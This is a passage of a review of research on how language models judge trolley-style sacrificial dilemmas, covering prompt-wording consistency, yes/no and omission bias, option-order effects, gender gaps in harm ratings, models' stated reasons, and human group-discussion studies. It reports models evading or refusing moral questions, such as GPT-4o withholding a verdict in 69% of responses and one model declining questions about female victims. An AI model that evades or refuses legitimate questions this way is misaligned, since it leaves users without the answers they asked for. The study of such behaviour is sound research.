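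Free-text answers show hesitation that a forced choice would hide, but someone has to classify them. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) coded 31 free-text responses to trolley prompts. In several, the model wrote that there was no one "right" answer but reported a confidence of 8. In one borderline case, it called diverting the trolley justifiable "from a utilitarian perspective" without endorsing that perspective. Rating scales have a similar problem, because a model can avoid a verdict without refusing by choosing the midpoint.

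Some researchers measure the probabilities that a model assigns to "yes" and "no" as the next piece of text, instead of collecting written answers. This gives an exact figure without repeated sampling, but comparing only those two words ignores the probability that the response will begin with "I'm sorry". On the original switch prompt, the comparison would miss most of what GPT-4o does. The method also works poorly for reasoning models, because their responses do not begin with a verdict.

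### The same prompt nine days later

Himmelreich sent GPT-4o the original switch prompt on two dates, using the same settings and model version. The model accepted the sacrifice in 30% of responses on 5 March 2026 and in 14% on 14 March. Random variation does not explain the drop, because the rate stayed between 30.0% and 30.4% across four successive batches of 250 requests in the first session.

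The main change was that the model gave a verdict less often. Responses without one rose from 49% to 69%. Acceptances fell from 59% to 45% of the clear verdicts, but the second figure is based on only 31 responses, so the difference could be due to chance. Pfeffer and colleagues had used the same model version and found that 28% of responses had no verdict and 57% of the clear verdicts were acceptances. Across the three sets of results, the share of responses that evaded or refused the question more than doubled, but there is no firm evidence that the balance of verdicts changed.

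A likely cause is a change in the safety filters or other software that OpenAI runs around the model. The company's interface returns a code, the system fingerprint, that identifies this configuration. Himmelreich did not record it but advises others to do so. Two researchers can evidently use the same model version and still be testing different systems.

### Saying no and doing nothing

In most sacrificial dilemmas, a model that answers "no" also recommends doing nothing. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) distinguishes omission bias, a tendency to favour inaction, from yes–no bias, a tendency to favour one of the two words whichever choice it stands for.

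Suppose someone is in an important meeting when a roommate has a serious problem. "Do you leave the meeting to help?" and "Do you stay in the meeting rather than help?" present the same choice, so a respondent who says no to both contradicts themselves and shows yes–no bias. To detect omission bias, a preference for inaction, researchers have to change the situation so that the other option requires no action. For instance, if the meeting has not started and the roommate is already asking for help, the person can help by staying where they are.

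*New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes four studies. In the first, 285 people from a representative American sample and four models (GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1) judged 13 moral dilemmas and 9 conflicts between self-interest and the common good. In the dilemmas, the models endorsed inaction more often than people did, whether or not the action broke a moral rule. The second study repeated this result with 474 people and reworded dilemmas, and found that most of the models also favoured answering "no". A third study with 491 people confirmed both biases in everyday conflicts adapted from Reddit.

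According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, answers to the two ways of asking about the Reddit cases differed by an average of 4.6 percentage points for people and 9.8 to 33.7 points for the models. In questions about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models did the same when it required action, but chose it 99.25% of the time when it did not.

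The fourth study looked for the source of the biases. Llama 3.1 showed both biases only after it was trained as a chatbot. Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 trained on people's answers in psychology experiments, showed neither. This suggests that chatbot training causes the biases, although the comparison covers only one family of models.

A model that rejects the push may only be showing a bias toward answering "no". Himmelreich partly checked for yes–no bias with a version of the switch prompt that asked "Should I NOT pull the lever?", so that "yes" meant leaving it alone. The reasoning models passed. o3-mini always answered "no", meaning pull the lever, and o3 never answered "yes". GPT-4o-mini had said yes to pulling the lever in 100% of responses, but it also said yes to leaving it alone in 91%. Its apparent support for the sacrifice was largely a tendency to say yes, which makes it a weaker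 example of a utilitarian model that does not reason. Himmelreich did not run this check on the footbridge case, but a general bias toward "no" cannot explain why GPT-4o always rejected the push there, because it said yes to pulling the lever whenever the prompt described the switch case.

*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) presents the largest of these tests of inaction, a benchmark of 218 paired scenarios derived from an existing collection of ambiguous moral choices. In one pair, a driver has injured a deer. In the first version, a friend will kill it humanely if the driver asks, and in the second, the friend will do so unless the driver objects. A model that answers no to both asking and objecting leaves the deer alive in the first version and lets it die in the second.

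Rates of this double "no" ranged from 55% for Google's small Gemma-3-12B to 6% for GPT-4o. Among more recent models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave it in 18% of pairs and Grok 4.3 in 12%. The typical rate is probably lower, because the researchers selected scenarios on which simulated philosophers disagreed. Their eight main models averaged 30% on the selected scenarios and 12% on the ones left out.

Lee and colleagues classify every pair of "no" answers as omission bias. But "no" always means inaction in their questions, so a model that simply tended to say "no" would give the same answers. Answering "no" twice is also not always a mistake, since it fits the view that causing a death is worse than allowing one. The researchers say that their measure does not imply that action or inaction is morally superior.

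The researchers also tried to reduce the bias through prompts. When the eight models reasoned step by step before answering, the average rate of answering "no" to both versions fell from 30% to 14%, but the rate of answering "yes" to both rose from 6% to 14%. A prompt to imagine the reversed version of the situation raised the rate of answering "no" to both to 57%. Telling a model to check its own consistency therefore does not replace showing it both versions.

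### Labels and option order

A model's habit of picking a particular label can look like a moral preference. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, re-examined a study in which models decided whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. They found that characteristics such as age were unevenly distributed between "Case 1" and "Case 2". If the young survive more often in Case 2, a model that tends to answer "Case 2" regardless of what it describes will seem to favour the young.

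They then gave the small, older model Llama 2 the same 50,000 scenarios, but replaced the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)". Almost every valid answer was "(B)", and nearly all the model's apparent moral preferences reversed. Presenting each pair in both orders removes much of this problem. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) does this for its one-word choices between wrongs.

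Training can make a model's verdicts more consistent when the options are reversed but barely change how often it sides with the narrator. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) trained a model to argue about moral questions. Reversing the options changed 14.3% of its verdicts on ambiguous dilemmas before training and 6.6% afterwards. But when the same conflict was told from each side in turn, the trained model sided with the narrator both times in 44% of cases, compared with 45.3% before training.

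### Rewordings that should change the answer

Giving the same answer to a reworded scenario is a strength only if the meaning hasn't changed. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) changed a few words in each of 30 short moral scenarios to make the moral situation very different. In one, someone who cut off an elder's beard "to shame him" now did it "to shave him". In another, a campaign to release wrongfully convicted prisoners became one to release rightfully convicted prisoners.

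The team randomly assigned 374 Americans to rate either the original or the reworded scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Four models rated both sets ten times. On the original scenarios, average human and model ratings correlated at 0.97 or higher. The rewording moved human ratings by 2.20 points on average, but moved GPT-4o-mini's by only 0.42. GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the original and reworded scenarios correlated at 0.99, compared with 0.54 for people. People's average rating of the prisoner campaign fell from 2.60 to −1.35, while GPT-4o-mini's went from 3.86 to 3.81.

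Llama 3.1 and Centaur did better, with average shifts of 1.18 and 1.25 points. Their correlations between the two sets did not differ significantly from the human one after correction for multiple tests, but further analysis showed that they reacted to the changes differently from people. The models may have taken "shave" for a misspelling of "shame", but that would mean they had not followed the instructions, which warned that odd wording was not an error.

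GPT-4o-mini changed its verdict on the footbridge case when "should I" became "is it permissible", but hardly reacted when the prisoners became guilty. How much it reacted to a change did not match the change's moral relevance, so excessive sensitivity to wording is only part of the problem. A test that used only harmless paraphrases would miss the weak reaction to guilt, and would give full marks to a model that ignored the details of a case.

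### Tests on newer models

Most of the models in these experiments are now old. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) tested five later ones, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5, on 100 scenarios. Ten scenarios came in two wordings, and each model gave both wordings the same verdict in at least nine of them. With so few pairs, the true rates of consistency could be some 20 points lower. All five models agreed on 79 of the 100 scenarios, which suggests that many were easy, and a paraphrase is unlikely to change an easy verdict.

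Madur's experiment also bears on the utilitarian turn. It switched reasoning on and off within the same model, which isolates the effect of reasoning better than comparing GPT-4o with o3-mini. The majority verdict changed in 1% of scenarios for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, 6% for GPT-5.5, 8% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 9% for Qwen3.5. The models changed the ethical theory they named as their basis more often, in 9% to 19% of scenarios. Reasoning therefore changed few majority verdicts, but Madur used light reasoning settings. Claude's reasoning averaged only 33 tokens (short pieces of text) per response.

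*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) ran a more demanding paraphrase test on medical decisions. It rewrote each morally important phrase in ten ways, changing between 20% and 100% of the words. On average, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro departed from their usual decision in fewer than 9% of trials, which was not significantly different from the 3% rate when the wording stayed the same.

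Together, these two studies suggest that newer models handle paraphrase much better than GPT-4o did. Neither study used the full set of checks on sacrificial dilemmas, so they do not show that the other problems have gone. Grok 4.3 still answered both versions of a scenario with the same word in about 27% of the pairs Lee and colleagues tested.

### A minimum consistency test

The failures above call for different remedies. Some changes to a prompt should leave the verdict alone, others should alter it, and a few turn one moral question into another. A minimum test for a sacrificial dilemma would include the following:

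| What the researcher varies | What to expect of a consistent model | What can go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases, with the case named and described | The same verdict | GPT-4o accepts the switch in 14% or 100% of responses |
| Order and labels of the options | The same option | A liking for "(B)" looks like a moral preference |
| "Should I?" and "Should I not?" | The opposite word | GPT-4o-mini says yes to both |
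| Which option requires action | Usually the same outcome; a stable difference may reflect a view about doing and allowing harm | A reluctance to act looks like respect for a rule |
| A morally important detail | A different verdict where the detail matters | Guilty and innocent prisoners receive the same rating |
| The date of testing | A similar spread of answers | GPT-4o's acceptance falls from 30% to 14% |

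Researchers should report answers to "Should I?" and "Is it permissible?" separately, because they are different questions. For each version, they should also report acceptances, rejections, evasions and refusals as percentages of all responses, so that readers can recalculate the results with refusals dropped or counted as inaction.

Such a test need not take more requests than the original study. Five paraphrases in two option orders, with positive and negative questions on two dates, make 40 combinations. The 1,000 requests that Pfeffer and colleagues used for one prompt would cover each combination 25 times. Each combination's estimate would be rough, but the researcher would learn how much the verdict depends on the wording, which repeating one prompt 1,000 times cannot show. Any average should be reported with that spread. Over Himmelreich's four footbridge prompts, for example, o3-mini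 accepted the push in 32% of responses on average, but no single prompt produced a rate close to 32%.

These problems affect a study less if it compares a model with itself under two conditions and keeps the wording the same. A bias towards answering "no" or towards inaction will then affect both conditions and may largely cancel out, which will not happen in a comparison between models because one may favour "no" where another favours "yes".

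## What single models judge and the reasons they give

Keshmirian and colleagues asked six language models, each working alone, to rate the harmful act in personal dilemmas from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). In the July 2025 version of the paper, the average ratings ranged from 2.66 for GPT-4.1 to 3.56 for QwQ. These are all below the neutral midpoint of 4, so the models leaned towards deontological judgements, though they may have approved of the harm in some individual dilemmas.

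The team compared the models using a statistical method that accounts for some dilemmas being easier to accept than others. QwQ's estimated odds of rating an act above any given point on the scale were about eight times GPT-4.1's. Gemma 3 had the second-highest ratings, and Llama 3.3, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 did not differ significantly from one another. Qwen3, the other reasoning model, was no more accepting than the older Qwen2.5, so reasoning training alone does not explain QwQ's high ratings.

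The team did not ask people to rate the same acts, so these ratings have no human benchmark. The July 2025 version shows that models tend to disapprove of direct harm, but it does not show that directness is the reason, because it does not compare solo ratings of personal and impersonal dilemmas.

### General attitudes to harm and to strangers

An older study, *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues, 2025), tested models on principles instead of cases. It gave the nine statements of the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale to 15 models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The researchers wrote six versions of the instructions, some with the scale reversed, and had each model answer every version ten times. They averaged the answers so that any bias toward high or low numbers would cancel out. They discarded 5 of the 30 averages because the model's answers varied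 too much to show a consistent attitude.

For comparison they used the 282 people who had helped to validate the original scale. A selection of the results shows how much the models varied:

| Respondent | Instrumental harm | Impartial beneficence |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3.31 | 3.65 |
| GPT-4 | 2.04 | 3.64 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 2.97 | 3.13 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.53 | 3.15 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 1.65 | 5.82 |
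| Gemma 1.1 7B | 2.42 | 6.14 |
| Yi-6B | 3.72 | 5.37 |

On instrumental harm, nine of the 11 usable model averages were significantly below the human average, and on impartial beneficence, 10 of the 14 were significantly above it. Most models rejected harming some people for the greater good but strongly endorsed equal concern for everyone. Marraffini and colleagues call this an "artificial" morality because it matches neither the views of ordinary people nor those of philosophers who hold any of the main moral theories.

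Utilitarians endorse both halves of the scale, since their theory implies that harming a few people to help many must sometimes be right. Deontology can explain why a model rejects such harm. But deontologists usually think people may put their own families and projects first, so deontology gives no particular reason to score highly on impartial beneficence.

A person can, however, consistently believe both that people owe a great deal to strangers and that nobody may harm one person to help another. In the study by Kahane and colleagues, people with more empathic concern tended to combine these views. Many of these models' judgments may be an exaggerated form of a familiar attitude rather than a new one.

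The label doesn't fit the more capable models well. GPT-4 scored about the same as people on impartial beneficence, while Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored lower. On average, all three disagreed with both parts of utilitarianism, impartial beneficence and instrumental harm. Marraffini and colleagues found that smaller models tended to endorse impartial beneficence most, although developers have not published the size of many commercial models. Rejection of instrumental harm was more consistent across models.

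Two checks support the averages. Nine of the models rated 90 new statements that GPT-4 had drafted and three experts on utilitarianism had reviewed. No average moved by more than 0.8 points. The human benchmark also seems reasonably stable, since an earlier survey of 15,420 people in ten Latin American countries produced averages of 3.38 for instrumental harm and 3.88 for impartial beneficence.

### Outcomes, norms and inaction

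Wu and Deng's CNI results help show whether a model that rejects harm is following a norm or prefers doing nothing. The table shows how often each of their three open models accepted the act when it answered alone and unobserved, followed by its estimated C (consequences), N (norms) and I (inaction) parameters.

| Dilemma or parameter | Qwen-1.5-14B | Llama3-8B | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden, benefits greater | 0% | 9% | 67% |
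| Forbidden, costs greater | 0% | 8% | 58% |
| Required, benefits greater | 42% | 75% | 75% |
| Required, costs greater | 58% | 58% | 92% |
| C | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| N | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.21 |
| I | 1 | 0.82 | 0.21 |

DeepSeek-R1 accepted most of the forbidden acts that did more harm than good, which no utilitarian would. Its answers suggest a readiness to act more than a concern for outcomes. It would still look strongly utilitarian in a test made up only of footbridge-type cases, where the forbidden act is beneficial. Llama3-8B and Qwen-1.5-14B, by contrast, were reluctant to act in general and rejected nearly all forbidden acts.

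None of the three models was clearly sensitive to consequences when it answered in private. People don't seem very sensitive to them on these tasks either, based on the study of Internet addiction. The people in that study were about as sensitive to norms as DeepSeek-R1, which differed from them mainly in its preference for acting.

Small differences in the table deserve little weight, since the gap between DeepSeek-R1's 67% and 58% amounts to one story. In another solo condition, Wu and Deng told the models that others would observe their decisions, and DeepSeek-R1's C rose to 0.11, which could also come from a few stories. The difference between DeepSeek-R1 and the other two models on forbidden acts is far too large to come from a few stories.

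### Male and female victims

Bolzoni and Capraro (2026), in *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, tested whether the victim's sex affects how models judge harm. They asked ten models released between April 2025 and June 2026 whether it was "ok" to abuse a woman, abuse a man, torture a woman or torture a man to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. Changing only the victim's sex alters neither the number of people at risk nor the rule against harming them. The models answered each question 50 times, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Nobody is killed in these cases, but they are sacrificial dilemmas in the broad sense because harming one person would prevent a catastrophe.

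| Model | Abuse, woman | Abuse, man | Torture, woman | Torture, man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.04 | 6.10 | 1.22 | 5.44 |
| Qwen3.6 | 1.00 | 7.00 | 5.08 | 6.88 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.48 | 7.00 | 7.00 | 7.00 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 4.12 | 4.78 | 4.84 | 6.20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 4.79 | 5.06 | 5.00 | 5.10 |
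| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.87 | 7.00 | 6.74 | 7.00 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 5.32 | 7.00 | 6.94 | 6.98 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 7.00 | 7.00 | 7.00 | 7.00 |

Seven of the ten models accepted at least one kind of violence significantly more readily against a man than against a woman. No model was significantly more willing to harm a woman. The remaining three models gave every case the lowest or the highest possible rating, so their ratings could not show a difference.

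Refusals had the same pattern. Claude Fable 5 declined to answer 16 of the 50 questions about abusing a woman, and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined eight questions about female victims. Neither model declined any questions about a man. Bolzoni and Capraro left these refusals out, which probably makes the two models look more accepting of violence against women than they are.

People show a bias in the same direction. In experiments by FeldmanHall and colleagues (2016), cited by Bolzoni and Capraro, participants were more willing to sacrifice a man than a woman in a footbridge dilemma. The models may have learned this tendency from human writing and amplified it. However, a general wish to protect women does not explain why Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave torturing a woman the maximum rating and abusing her almost the minimum. Bolzoni and Capraro suggest that the word "abuse" matters because of its place in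 public debate about violence against women. This explanation fits the results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6, but GPT-5.5 also had a large gap for torture, and Mistral Small 4 had a significant gap only for torture.

These figures all come from a single English wording. *When the Top Answer Decides* (Havinga, 2026) used ten wordings and reversed the rating scale in half of the prompts. It tested six "decision models", language models that return probabilities for a fixed set of answers so that other software can act on them. The acts ranged from insults to torture, and the disasters to prevent included a pandemic, a bomb and a nuclear apocalypse. In all 120 combinations of model, act and disaster, the average rating was higher when the victim was a man.

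The size of the gap ranged from 0.03 points to well over 2. It was small for harassment, abuse and torture when the act prevented no disaster, perhaps because such acts then receive very low ratings whoever the victim is. A longer story with named characters had produced a gap of 4.65 points in GPT-4, but it produced at most 0.88 points in the six decision models. The direction of the bias holds across many wordings, but its size depends on the model and the story.

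### The most recent models

Bolzoni and Capraro's results for Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are among the most recent on any sacrificial dilemma. As of early December 2026, there appear to be no published results for those models' successors, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4.

These three models do not seem to share a position. GPT-5.5 nearly always rejected violence against a woman, while Gemini 3.1 Pro usually accepted it. Claude Fable 5's ratings stayed close to 5 ("somewhat agree") on every question. The product built around a model may also affect its answers. Copilot rejected everything, whereas GPT-5.5 accepted most violence against men, although Microsoft said only that Copilot used a model from the GPT-5 family.

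The five models that Madur tested agreed on most of the 100 scenarios, and switching on reasoning hardly changed their overall agreement. On the 21 scenarios that divided them without reasoning, the average number of model pairs that agreed, out of 10 possible, rose from 5.4 to 6.7 with reasoning. That rise may not be due to reasoning. Madur selected these scenarios because the models had disagreed about them without reasoning, and some of that disagreement was presumably chance, so agreement would tend to rise in any second test.

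### Reasons before and after the answer

In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) examined the reasons that more than 50 models gave for their choices in 640 short dilemmas. In each dilemma, a self-driving car's brakes have failed and it must hit one of two groups. Each group has one to five people, who may differ in sex, age, fitness or social status. In one case, the car must hit either a doctor or a criminal. In half of the dilemmas, one group is larger than the other.

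The researchers read about 100 responses and listed 16 reasons. They classed eight as consequentialist, or based on outcomes, such as saving the most lives, those with the longest life ahead, or those who will contribute most to society. The other eight, which they classed as deontological, include treating all lives as equal, protecting the vulnerable, following the law and choosing at random. The researchers then used another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to label the reasons in each response. On a sample, its labels agreed fairly well with human annotators' labels (an F1 score of 0.82, where 1 would be perfect).

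A score from −1 (only deontological reasons) to 1 (only consequentialist reasons) summarises the balance in each response. The labelling model ranks the reasons, and the first has a weight of 1, the second 1/2, the third 1/3, and so on. The score is the total consequentialist weight minus the total deontological weight, divided by the total weight of all reasons. For example, a response that appeals first to the number of lives (consequentialist) and then to equality (deontological) would score (1 − 1/2)/(1 + 1/2), or about 0.33.

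The team asked models either to reason step by step and then decide, or to decide and then explain. The average score was 0.05 for reasons given before the decision and 0.23 for those given after it. The first score is almost exactly balanced between consequentialism and deontology, although Samway and colleagues describe the reasons behind it as tending to favour deontology. These reasons also varied by topic. They were mostly consequentialist (0.36) when the choice depended on age, probably because length of life is an obvious consideration, and more often deontological (−0.14) when it depended on gender.

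Models that reasoned first saved the larger group in 79% of the unequal cases, compared with 64% for those that decided first. Yet the models that reasoned first gave less consequentialist reasons. The way Samway and colleagues classify reasons helps to explain this. They treat the equal value of all lives as a deontological reason, although utilitarians also count everyone equally. If each life has equal value, five lives usually outweigh one. Models that appealed to equality more often also saved the larger group more often.

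The change in decisions also makes the reasons harder to compare. The number of lives saved cannot justify choosing one doctor over five criminals, but a model can cite the doctor's future contribution to society. Some of the shift towards consequentialist reasons after the decision may therefore reflect different choices rather than different explanations of the same choices. Comparing only responses with the same verdict would separate these possibilities.

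The researchers also compared each of six reasoning models with the most similar model that lacked reasoning training or had its reasoning mode switched off. The reasoning models saved the larger group more often in all six pairs, by 2 to 29 percentage points, and gave more consequentialist reasons in five. In cases where the groups differed in size, QwQ saved the larger one 93% of the time, compared with 77% for Qwen2.5. This is consistent with QwQ's higher ratings in the experiment by Keshmirian and colleagues. Switching on reasoning in one version of Qwen3 raised its rate only from 95% to 100%.

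Later training affected the style of reasons less predictably. Samway and colleagues examined 12 versions of one model, each trained further on a different set of preferred and rejected answers. The reasons became more consequentialist in most versions but slightly more deontological in one, with changes in the score from −0.05 to 0.24. The versions' choices seemed to change less than their reasons did, since the share of cases in which they saved the larger group changed by no more than nine percentage points.

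These dilemmas resemble Foot's runaway tram more than the footbridge case. The car will kill someone either way, and nobody's death is the means of saving anyone else. Saving the larger group in such cases is compatible with most deontological theories, so the results cannot show whether a model would push a man off a bridge to save others.

### How far to trust the stated reasons

The moral theories that models say they use do not closely match their verdicts. In Madur's experiment, Gemini 3 Flash called its basis utilitarian in about 59% of responses, and GPT-5.5 chose the deontological label more often than any other model, but the two usually gave the same verdict. An exploratory search of the models' visible reasoning for phrases typical of each theory did not consistently support the labels either.

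Longer arguments are also hard to classify automatically. Keshmirian and colleagues ran two emotion classifiers on the arguments their models wrote in the solo condition. One classifier identified disgust as the main emotion in 39% of them, while the other labeled 82% neutral. The classifiers use different sets of labels, but anyone who used only one would get a very different impression of how the models argue depending on which they chose.

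The reasons a model states may not be the ones that produced its verdict. Samway and colleagues found that the reasons a model typically gave before deciding were a better predictor of how often it saved the larger group than the explanations it typically gave afterwards. They take this as a sign that reasoning before the decision is more faithful to how the model decides. The support is weak, because the correlations compare models with one another and do not track individual decisions. A stronger test would be to change a reason partway through a response and see whether the verdict changes.

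*Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) reports that none of the 69 papers in a survey of the field tested whether a model's verdicts were actually based on the justifications it gave. All but one evaluated the verdicts, and 75% compared them with a reference answer, such as the judgements of paid online workers. Only 41% tested consistency, and 15% assessed whether verdicts were reasonable.

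Snoswell and colleagues object to reference answers on philosophical grounds. They argue that reasonable people disagree on most complex moral problems, so there is no single correct answer for a model to match. A majority vote does not solve this, because combining many people's judgements can produce verdicts that contradict one another. They propose to expect from models what people in a pluralistic society expect from each other. A model should keep its verdicts within an acceptable range, give adequate reasons for them, treat morally similar cases alike, and make only the kinds of mistakes a reasonable agent might make. People can then predict its behaviour and cooperate with it even when they disagree with it.

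The proposal handles some of the results above well. Thoughtful people could defend a model's answer whether it accepts or rejects torture to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. But it is hard to think of an adequate reason for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to approve of torturing a woman and abusing a man but condemn abusing a woman. Comparing the model's answers with average human ratings might even excuse part of this gender gap, because people have a similar bias.

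This approach works less well for the trolley cases themselves, because researchers must first decide which cases are similar before they can test whether a model treats them alike. A utilitarian sees the same choice at the switch and on the footbridge, and would call a model inconsistent for accepting one sacrifice and rejecting the other, while a deontologist would expect that pattern. Researchers must also decide where the range of acceptable answers ends, which brings back a milder form of the reference answer. Asking models for their reasons helps, since a researcher can take the principle a model gives for the footbridge and test it on the loop variant or the doctor's override.

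Snoswell and colleagues also criticise tests that pick out the morally relevant facts in advance, which nearly all the surveyed papers used. Sacrificial dilemmas are an extreme example because they state who will die under each option and leave out almost everything else. A model that gives excellent reasons in these dilemmas might still overlook a moral problem in ordinary emails or medical notes.

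### Switch-type and personal cases compared

The most consistent difference is that models, like people, accept a sacrifice more readily at the switch than on the footbridge. When Himmelreich described the scenes in full, four OpenAI models nearly always accepted the sacrifice at the switch but accepted the one on the footbridge in only 0% to 71% of responses. Other studies fit this pattern, though they tested only one of the two kinds of case. Models usually save the larger group when a car must hit someone, and most of those tested reject direct harm or the general principle that such harm can be justified.

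Approval falls much further between the two types of case for some models than for others. GPT-4o rejected every push, while o3-mini accepted most. Some models also accept serious direct harm. DeepSeek-R1 accepted most forbidden acts regardless of their consequences, and DeepSeek V4-Flash gave torture and abuse the highest possible rating every time.

The cause of the difference is less certain than its direction, because the footbridge case differs from the switch case in more than directness. To find out whether directness alone lowers a model's approval, researchers would need ratings from single models on matched pairs of cases, such as the two versions of the doctor's case.

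## What discussion does to human moral judgement

Several experiments have found that groups of people accept a harmful but beneficial act more readily than individuals do. This utilitarian boost is small, and other researchers have found no boost or a shift in the opposite direction. In the July 2025 version of their paper on language models, Keshmirian and colleagues treated the boost as established and drew their main dilemmas from this earlier research on human discussion.

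### Before, during and after a discussion

The title of the model study alludes to *Many heads are more utilitarian than one* (Keshmirian, Deroy and Bahrami, 2022), which reports two experiments. Keshmirian's doctoral thesis, *Moral Decisions in (and for) Groups* (2021), describes both in detail. In the first experiment, 73 people came to a laboratory in Munich in 16 groups of four or five. Each person read 16 stories alone and rated the main character's decision from 1 (not acceptable at all) to 7 (totally acceptable). The group then discussed eight of the stories for three minutes each and agreed on a rating. Finally, everyone rated all 16 stories again in private.

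Half of the stories came from the dilemmas Greene and colleagues used in 2001. The team wrote the other eight about choices closer to ordinary life, including some in which the character breaks a norm by doing nothing. In one, a journalist discovers that a foreign government ordered a murder in Germany. Publishing the evidence would destroy a trade deal that will create 10,000 jobs, so the journalist keeps quiet. In every story, the character breaks a norm for the greater good and the expected benefits follow.

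Private ratings of the stories that groups later discussed averaged 3.99 before the discussion, and the groups' ratings averaged 4.25. Discussion raised the odds of a rating above any given point on the scale by about 45%. Ratings rose in stories about inaction as well as action, so the increase did not come only from a stronger preference for action. When people rated the stories privately again, their ratings returned to their original level.

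The researchers considered three ways in which a group might affect its members. People might try to look trustworthy by defending moral rules in public, which would make groups more deontological. Discussion might improve their reasoning, which would make them more utilitarian both in the group and afterwards. Or being in a group might make it less stressful to approve of breaking a norm, in which case the increase in utilitarian judgements should disappear once people are alone. The results fitted the stress hypothesis best, but the researchers had not included it in the plan they registered before the experiment.

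A second experiment tested the stress hypothesis more directly. Seventy people met on Zoom in 15 groups, nearly all of four or five, and judged eight of the original stories. They also filled in a short anxiety questionnaire after each stage. Ratings averaged 3.87 in the first private stage, 4.11 in the groups and 4.01 in the second private stage. Anxiety was lower after the group stage than before it, and lower still at the end.

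The boost was smaller than in the laboratory, raising the odds by about 30%. The team had chosen the eight stories by their effect sizes in the first experiment, which probably made a boost easier to find. This time the boost did not clearly disappear. More than half of it remained in the final private ratings, which did not differ significantly from either the group ratings or the first private ones.

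Like the human participants, the agents in the language model study give their last ratings privately, so those ratings are best compared with the humans' second private ratings. The humans' second private ratings did not differ significantly from their first in either experiment.

### How the members' opinions shape the verdict

In an earlier study, *"Me" versus "We" in moral dilemmas* (2020), Curşeu, Fodor and colleagues had 221 people judge ten dilemmas alone and then in small groups. The groups were more utilitarian than their average member but less so than their most utilitarian member. Keshmirian, Deroy and Bahrami found the same pattern in Munich, where the most utilitarian member of each group gave ratings averaging 4.76.

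Curşeu and colleagues found that groups whose members differed more in their initial judgements reached less utilitarian decisions. Minority influence, in which a few members sway the rest, statistically accounted for this link. Majority influence had no significant effect.

In Munich, when most members leaned towards the utilitarian side before discussing a story, the odds of a higher group rating were about five times as great as when most leaned the other way. This difference is much larger than the boost itself, but a pull towards the majority does not explain why ratings rose overall. The average private rating was almost exactly at the midpoint of the scale, so such a pull should have raised the ratings of some stories and lowered others, with little effect on the average.

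In *The effects of individual moral inclinations on group moral conformity*, Marton-Alper, Sobeh and Shamay-Tsoory had 346 people rate trolley-like decisions online before and after seeing other people's ratings. Participants with utilitarian inclinations conformed more often, and to a greater extent, than those with deontological ones. If people behave the same way in conversation, conformity should make groups slightly less utilitarian.

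### Experiments that found no boost

In the conference talk *Compromising on Moral Issues*, Germar reported two preregistered studies that found evidence against a boost. Participants judged ten dilemmas alone, then in groups, then alone again, as in Munich. But they rated both the utilitarian and the deontological option, with separate ratings for how acceptable and how morally required each was.

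Groups judged both options more acceptable and less required than individuals had. Germar describes this as agreement on the least common denominator. Members who disagree about what someone must do can still agree that either choice is acceptable.

This seriously challenges the Munich results, because those participants rated only how acceptable the utilitarian decision was. A group that had become more tolerant of both choices would have given higher ratings and looked more utilitarian. The same problem affects any experiment in which language models judge only whether the harmful act is acceptable.

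Germar also found that groups moved towards their majority's opinion and that members' private judgements had changed afterwards. This contradicts the first Munich experiment, in which private opinions returned to what they had been.

*Fickle Judgments in Moral Dilemmas* (Hashimoto, Maeda and Matsumura, 2022) reports a shift away from utilitarian judgements among 119 female students in Japan. The students answered three times whether they should pull the lever in the switch case, first within five seconds, then without a time limit, and finally after a discussion of about five minutes in groups of three or four. The share in favour of pulling the lever fell from 52.9% to 43.7% and then to 37.0%.

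The discussion may not have caused the last part of this fall. Support had already dropped nine points before the students talked, and no comparison group answered a third time without discussion. The groups also did not have to agree on a verdict. Still, the result shows no sign of a boost, even in a case where most people in other countries accept the sacrifice.

### Four explanations of the boost

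Researchers have proposed several reasons why groups might be more utilitarian. They differ in which part of the judgement would change, and in what would happen when the members are alone again.

| Explanation | Expected change in a group | Expected judgements afterwards, alone |
|---|---|---|
| Lower stress | Less sensitivity to norms | As before the discussion, if the stress returns |
| Shared responsibility | Less reluctance to act or to break a norm | As before the discussion |
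| Social connection | More acceptance of harm among members who feel close | Depends on whether the feeling lasts |
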